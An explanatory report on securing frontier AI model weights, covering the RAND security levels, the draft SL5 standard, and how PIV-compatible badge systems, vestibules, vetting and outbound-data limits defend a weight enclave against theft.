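In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, sorted attackers into five grades and described the protection a developer would need against each. It drew on published sources and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it:

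| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main physical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's data center with guards |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Entry for authorized people only, logged visits, and cameras, alarms and ID readers at the company's offices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public space to the machines, with regular searches for intruders and hidden devices |
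| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Guards and electronic systems on every route, and no phones, laptops or USB sticks near the machines |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Several armed guards, frequent inspection of equipment, and nobody working on the system alone |

RAND does not specify a badge technology at any security level. It asks only that the company own and manage the ID readers for secure areas. A separate RAND list of controls for model weights includes badge systems, guards and surveillance but does not specify a kind of card.

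The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organization could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### The SL5 Standard

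Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the top level, SL5, into draft requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft is written as additions to NIST's SP 800-53 catalog and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. It assumes attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

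The draft divides a site into Red Zones, which contain every computer with a network path to protected information, and Black Zones, which contain none. The Red Zone has one or more weight enclaves, which are isolated networks for the computers that use the weights directly. An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and signed, and its hardware limits how much data can leave. Each enclave must be in a single building, but Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether it needs its own rack, room or building.

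They set these rules for people entering a Red Zone:

- Every entrance and exit has a vestibule with two interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect tailgating.
- Only people with the company's highest internal clearance, SenL-5, may enter without an escort.
- Two authorized people must be present at all times.
- Everyone else, including vendors and staff one clearance level lower, needs a continuous escort, and the company must log what they do.
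- Nobody may bring in wireless devices, and the room may not contain cameras or microphones.

A PIV reader that requires a card and PIN would provide multi-factor authentication. The wireless rule is harder to apply because a PIV card has an antenna, and the draft does not specify whether a contactless card counts as a wireless device.

### What ICD 705 requires at the door

The draft draws on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) for the construction of Red Zones. ICD 705 governs the rooms where the US government keeps sensitive compartmented information, which is secret intelligence that only specifically approved people may see.

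The technical specifications for ICD 705 allow someone inside who recognizes the staff to control entry. If nobody is watching the door, an automated system must verify two of three factors: a badge, a PIN and a biometric. A PIV card used with PKI-AUTH and a PIN could meet that requirement. NIST calls for three factors in an Exclusion area, so a company that wanted to follow both sets of rules would also need a biometric.

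Much of ICD 705 covers parts of the room other than the door. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with sensors on every entry point and motion detectors inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. The SL5 draft also requires shielding against radio signals that escape from the equipment, because an attacker outside could extract information from them.

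The SL5 draft could weaken these rules by having the company's own security chief or site security manager accredit the facility. A government official normally accredits a room for intelligence secrets. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that self-certification may not provide meaningful assurance. It also creates a conflict of interest if the company is in a hurry to start using the building.

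### Other guidance and what developers disclose

Existing security standards don't fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used ones, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a single-owner data center that trains frontier models. It found that the standards weren't designed for such a facility, although many of their controls still apply.

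One of the gaps it identified affects where a company puts its strictest entry controls. During training, computers regularly save checkpoints, which are portable copies of the unfinished model that let training resume after a failure. If a company requires three-factor entry to the room with the AI chips but stores checkpoints behind an ordinary office door, a thief could still steal the model by taking a checkpoint.

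The foundation recommends starting with SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and adding requirements for AI. NIST is also developing additions, but its January outline (NIST, 2026) assumes that an organization already has the controls for moderate-impact systems, a lower starting point. In July, NIST released an initial public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which studies threats and gaps and makes some basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, quotes the draft's advice to use "strict identity and access management" and sometimes to disconnect systems from outside networks. Both NIST documents are still some way from being a finished government standard for a site that expects attacks from the most capable states.

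RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a more specific design, for SL5 facilities that only run trained models. Data diodes, which pass data in only one direction, separate parts of the system. RAND says a company could build such a facility today with proven technology. This is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 conclusion, but it covers a narrower task. The facility would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

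Outsiders know little about how close AI companies are to these levels. Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security*, said this information was not public, but estimated from personal contact with the companies that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few working on SL4 and some far behind. That estimate is informal and more than a year old. Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models, publish general entry procedures for their data centers but do not say which rooms hold weights.

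The SL5 Standard's acknowledgments list senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors. This shows that the companies' security teams are interested in the problem, but not that either company has adopted the draft. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, judges that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states.

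### Who may hold a PIV card

Suppose a federal employee leaves his agency to run the computers in an AI company's weight enclave. He has to return his PIV card, because only federal employees and contractors may have one. If the company also has a government contract, an agency might sponsor him for a new card, but only for its own purposes. He would lose that card when the contract ended, even if he still worked in the enclave.

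Two related cards are open to other people. The first, PIV-Interoperable (PIV-I), follows the same technical specifications and rules for proving identity as PIV, according to GSA's *Personal Identity Verification Interoperable 101* (2022). A federal agency or an approved private issuer can provide the card.

The main difference is that NIST requires a background investigation for every PIV cardholder, whereas a PIV-I card carries no standard assurance about the holder's background. A PIV-I card confirms Haddad's identity, but the organization that relies on it must find out whether he is trustworthy. Agencies may use PIV-I for people who do not need a PIV card or cannot get one, such as visiting scientists and foreign nationals who have not lived in the United States long enough for an investigation. The Department of Commerce's *PIV-I* page describes PIV-I as a credential for non-federal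 employees who need access to the department's computer systems for six months or less.

Commercial Identity Verification (CIV) uses the same technology and data model as PIV-I, but the issuer doesn't have to follow the federal policies for issuing and using the cards, according to *Commercial Identity Verification*, a page from the card manufacturer CardLogix. A company can therefore set its own rules.

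| | PIV | PIV-I | CIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold it | Federal employees and contractors | People outside the PIV rules, including private companies' staff | Anyone the issuer chooses |
| Who vets the holder | The federal government | Nobody, unless the organization relying on the card does | The issuer, if it chooses to |
| Use at federal doors | Any agency can authenticate it | Agencies may choose to accept it | Outside the federal system of trust |
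| Outside checks on the issuer | Annual independent audits | Annual independent audits | None, unless the issuer arranges them |

Private issuers of PIV-I cards must fill the agency code, system code and credential number with nines, so all their cards have the same 14-digit identifier, 9999 9999 999999. If a company's door system listed Haddad only by that number, it would also admit employees of other companies who carry privately issued PIV-I cards. GSA recommends using the card UUID, which is unique to each card, and warns against accepting PIV-I at unattended doors that use only the 14-digit identifier.

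An AI company would have to vet most of its staff itself, whichever card it chose. Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to direct custody of the weights. Every employee would fill in a questionnaire modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the company would check the answers against sources that private firms can lawfully use. For the top two levels, it would interview the employee and references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

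They concede that private vetting is inherently limited and may not be enough against states, which can prepare a candidate for years. But an AI company could not simply require everyone to pass a federal investigation instead, even if the government offered to conduct the investigations. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that a very high proportion of these companies' technical staff are not US citizens and that the US clearance process is too slow for the industry.

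### Six ways to get at the weights

Suppose 50 people may enter the enclave where Haddad works, which is the limit RAND suggests at SL3 for direct access to weights on an isolated network. The company uses PIV-compatible cards and requires PKI-CAK and BIO together at the enclave door, so each person proves three factors there. The table shows how much this helps:

| Threat | What the card check does | What else the site needs |
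|---|---|---|
| Copied badge | Refuses a copy without the private key | Protection for the issuer's signing key |
| Stolen badge | Refuses a thief without the PIN and fingerprint | Quick removal from the access list |
| Tailgater | Nothing | A vestibule with sensors |
| Compromised door system | Very little | Guards, separate alarms and control over changes to the list |
| Authorized insider | Records the entry | Vetting, a second person and searches at the exit |
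| Remote theft | Nothing at the door, though the card can also secure computer logins | An isolated network and a limit on outgoing data |

#### Copied and stolen badges

PIV is strongest against copying, because a PIV reader holds no master key that an attacker could steal. RAND describes how researchers from the security firm F-Secure used a flaw in one maker's hotel locks to copy master keys.

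The issuer's signing key is the closest thing to a master key. With it, an attacker could make a card with a valid certificate in Haddad's name. The company can guard against this by storing Haddad's real certificate when he registers and accepting only the public key in it. The forged card has a different key pair, so it fails. Federal door systems must cope with certificates that other agencies replace without notice, but a site with 50 people can ask each of them to register again in person. (All of this assumes that nobody can derive a private key from a public one, so the site also needs to follow the move to post-quantum cryptography.)

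A thief who steals Haddad's card has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN in ten tries, and still needs a matching fingerprint. A state might find it easier to threaten Haddad or his family. RAND lists extortion among the ways to steal weights, and a card reader can't detect whether the person using it is acting freely.

#### Tailgaters and the two-person rule

A card check cannot count the people who go through the door. A vestibule can prevent tailgating by keeping the inner door locked until the outer door has closed and sensors have detected only one person inside.

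However, if the vestibule admits one person at a time and the enclave is empty, the first person to arrive will be alone inside, which breaks the SL5 draft's two-person rule. Thiergart and colleagues don't explain how to resolve this. The door system could follow these rules:

| Authorized people already inside | Someone wants to enter | Someone wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | Open only after two people have authenticated, and admit them together | Not applicable |
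| Two | Admit one person | Both must leave together |
| Three or more | Admit one person | Let one person leave |

The vestibule would need to hold two people and check that exactly two are inside. The system would also need to reliably record who leaves. In a fire, the doors must let everyone out regardless of the count, and guards would then have to search the room before work resumed.

#### A compromised door system

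An attacker who breaks into the door system's server can add an accomplice to the access control list. If the accomplice has a genuine card, PIN and fingerprint, every check succeeds. An attacker who takes over the door's controller can unlock the door without any checks. The cameras may not help if they are connected to the same network. RAND cites a hack of the security company Verkada in which activists gained access to live and archived video from its customers' cameras.

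This is why RAND asks for independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It calls for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The card, PIN and fingerprint count as three authentication factors, but if one controller makes the final decision about all three, they are a single layer. A guard with a separate list of the 50 names would be a second layer, and an alarm system with its own wiring and power could be a third.

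The company can also make the door system harder to attack by keeping the server and controllers inside the protected area, disconnecting them from the office network, and requiring two administrators to approve every change to the list. Because the list has only 50 people on it, someone could compare all of it with a printed copy each morning.

#### An authorized insider

Haddad's own card opens the door whatever he plans to do inside, as Aaron Alexis's did at the Washington Navy Yard. The entry log might deter him and help investigators afterward, but it will not stop him from copying the weights.

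RAND puts more emphasis on limiting what authorized people can do. At SL3, it would let only 20 people make copies of the weights and have everyone else use software that makes copying difficult. Some of its experts wanted to reduce the number of people with any access to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also recommends training colleagues to report concerns. It cites a Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

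Guards have to look for storage devices at the exit, which is harder because some drives will leave the room legitimately. Under the SL5 draft, staff are to use encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the enclave's limited connection. Guards therefore need to know which drive to expect, who approved it and where it is going. The draft also requires two people to authorize important operations on the weights.

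*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the theft of techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. An employee can remember such a technique and explain it to someone else without copying any files. The paper recommends dividing knowledge among staff so that fewer people have the complete picture. Locked doors between project areas can support this, but they cannot stop colleagues from talking elsewhere.

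#### Remote theft

Using PIV cards to control doors does not stop a remote attacker. The cards can still help a little, because employees can also use them to log in to computers, and an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password cannot use it without the card. But malicious software on the employee's workstation could wait until the employee logs in and then use the open session.

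A limit on outgoing data gives much stronger protection. RAND advises planners to assume that a thief would compress each weight to four bits, which reduces a trillion-weight model from two terabytes to 500 gigabytes. An ordinary data center connection of 10 billion bits per second could send that in less than seven minutes. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a limit RAND gives as an example for SL3, it would take:

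500,000,000,000 ÷ 400,000 = 1,250,000 hours, or about 143 years.

RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, but even that would take about 36 years.

The limit has to suit the work, however. For an isolated network at SL5, RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes to leave each month if several people review and approve every transfer. If the reviewers grew careless, someone could take out the compressed model in ten months. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others said they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

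### Reasons to use the federal system

These tests suggest that PIV's technology is a good choice for the doors, even though it addresses only two of the six threats. The doors need no secret keys, GSA has already tested the equipment, and the company can use NIST's progression from one to three authentication factors to plan the route from the fence to the enclave.

Using a federally recognized card also helps if government staff visit often. The company could install the federal trust anchor on a reader at reception and authenticate an inspector's PIV card without issuing a badge. The reader would confirm the inspector's identity, but the inspector would still need an escort inside. A PIV-I card could also help Haddad enter federal buildings that accept it. At a government-run facility, such as one of RAND's proposed sites for national security work, staff may already have PIV cards or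 Common Access Cards, and a second badge system would add little.

### Reasons for a private site to avoid it

Most of the federal PIV system exists so that organizations can recognize one another's cards. According to CardLogix, well over 5 million PIV cards have been issued. A company with one enclave and 50 authorized people needs very little of that system, because it issues every card and controls every door itself.

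The outside services that make a card widely recognized also create new ways for the site's security to fail. GSA counts more than 100 audited certification authorities in the federal system. If the enclave's door accepted cards from all of them, a mistake or break-in at any one could let an impostor in with a card in Haddad's name, unless the door also checked for the key he had registered.

The door would also need fresh revocation data from an outside issuer, so a long network failure could lock out all 50 people. An online query at every tap would also let an outside service record when each person arrived. A state that broke into that service could learn who worked in the enclave and when only two of them were there.

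Cost matters less than it would for a large agency, because 50 cards and a few readers are cheap compared with AI chips. Management attention is scarcer than money, and a company that took a year to become a PIV-I issuer and then faced annual audits would have less time for the vestibule, vetting and data limits, which address more of the threats.

### A PIV-compatible card that the site runs itself

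The company can keep the useful parts of PIV and leave the federal system out, as CIV allows. It could do this in five steps:

1. It sets up its own certification authority on a computer with no network connection, and requires two people to be present whenever someone uses it.
2. It vets the 50 people and gives each of them a card in person. The chip generates its own private keys.
3. It configures the doors to trust only this authority and stores each person's certificate in the door system.
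4. It requires one factor at the fence, two at the Red Zone and three at the enclave, with all three checked at the enclave door.
5. When someone leaves, two administrators remove that person from the list and the guards collect the card.

Revocation then takes minutes and needs no outside connection. The company can also depart from FIPS 201 where its own risks differ. For example, it could order cards without an antenna and read them only through their metal contacts. This would settle the question about wireless devices and prevent anyone from reading or relaying a card by radio from a few feet away. Inserting a card takes longer than tapping it, but with 50 people a queue is unlikely. The company could also switch to post-quantum keys as soon as suitable cards and readers existed, without waiting for other organizations.

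A private authority that issues PIV-compatible cards fits RAND's general advice about custom security. RAND warns that organizations at SL1 and SL2 that build their own systems are more likely to introduce weaknesses than to fix them. From SL3 upward, it considers more custom work justified if the organization builds on well-established technology. The organization would run the authority itself, but the cryptography and card commands come from a standard tested for two decades.

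The company would still have to do its own testing, because GSA tests products with federal certificates and a reader may handle private ones differently. Each certificate includes a code for the policy under which the authority issued it, and GSA warns that some door systems look for the PIV code on PIV-I cards and fail to validate the cards. An installer might turn off the policy check, or even the whole certificate check, to make the cards work. Before the enclave opens, the company should therefore test every door with its own set of faulty cards, including a revoked card, a card with a copied certificate and the wrong key, and a card from an authority the site does not trust.

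The greater weakness is that nobody outside the company has to check any of this. The same managers could run the authority, approve the access list and certify the building under the SL5 draft. A corrupt manager could issue an extra card and add its holder to the list, and a busy one could forget to collect a card, as many federal officials did. An independent auditor could compare the authority's record of issued certificates with the access list, the personnel records and the cards themselves, and could ask to see every card because there are only 50.
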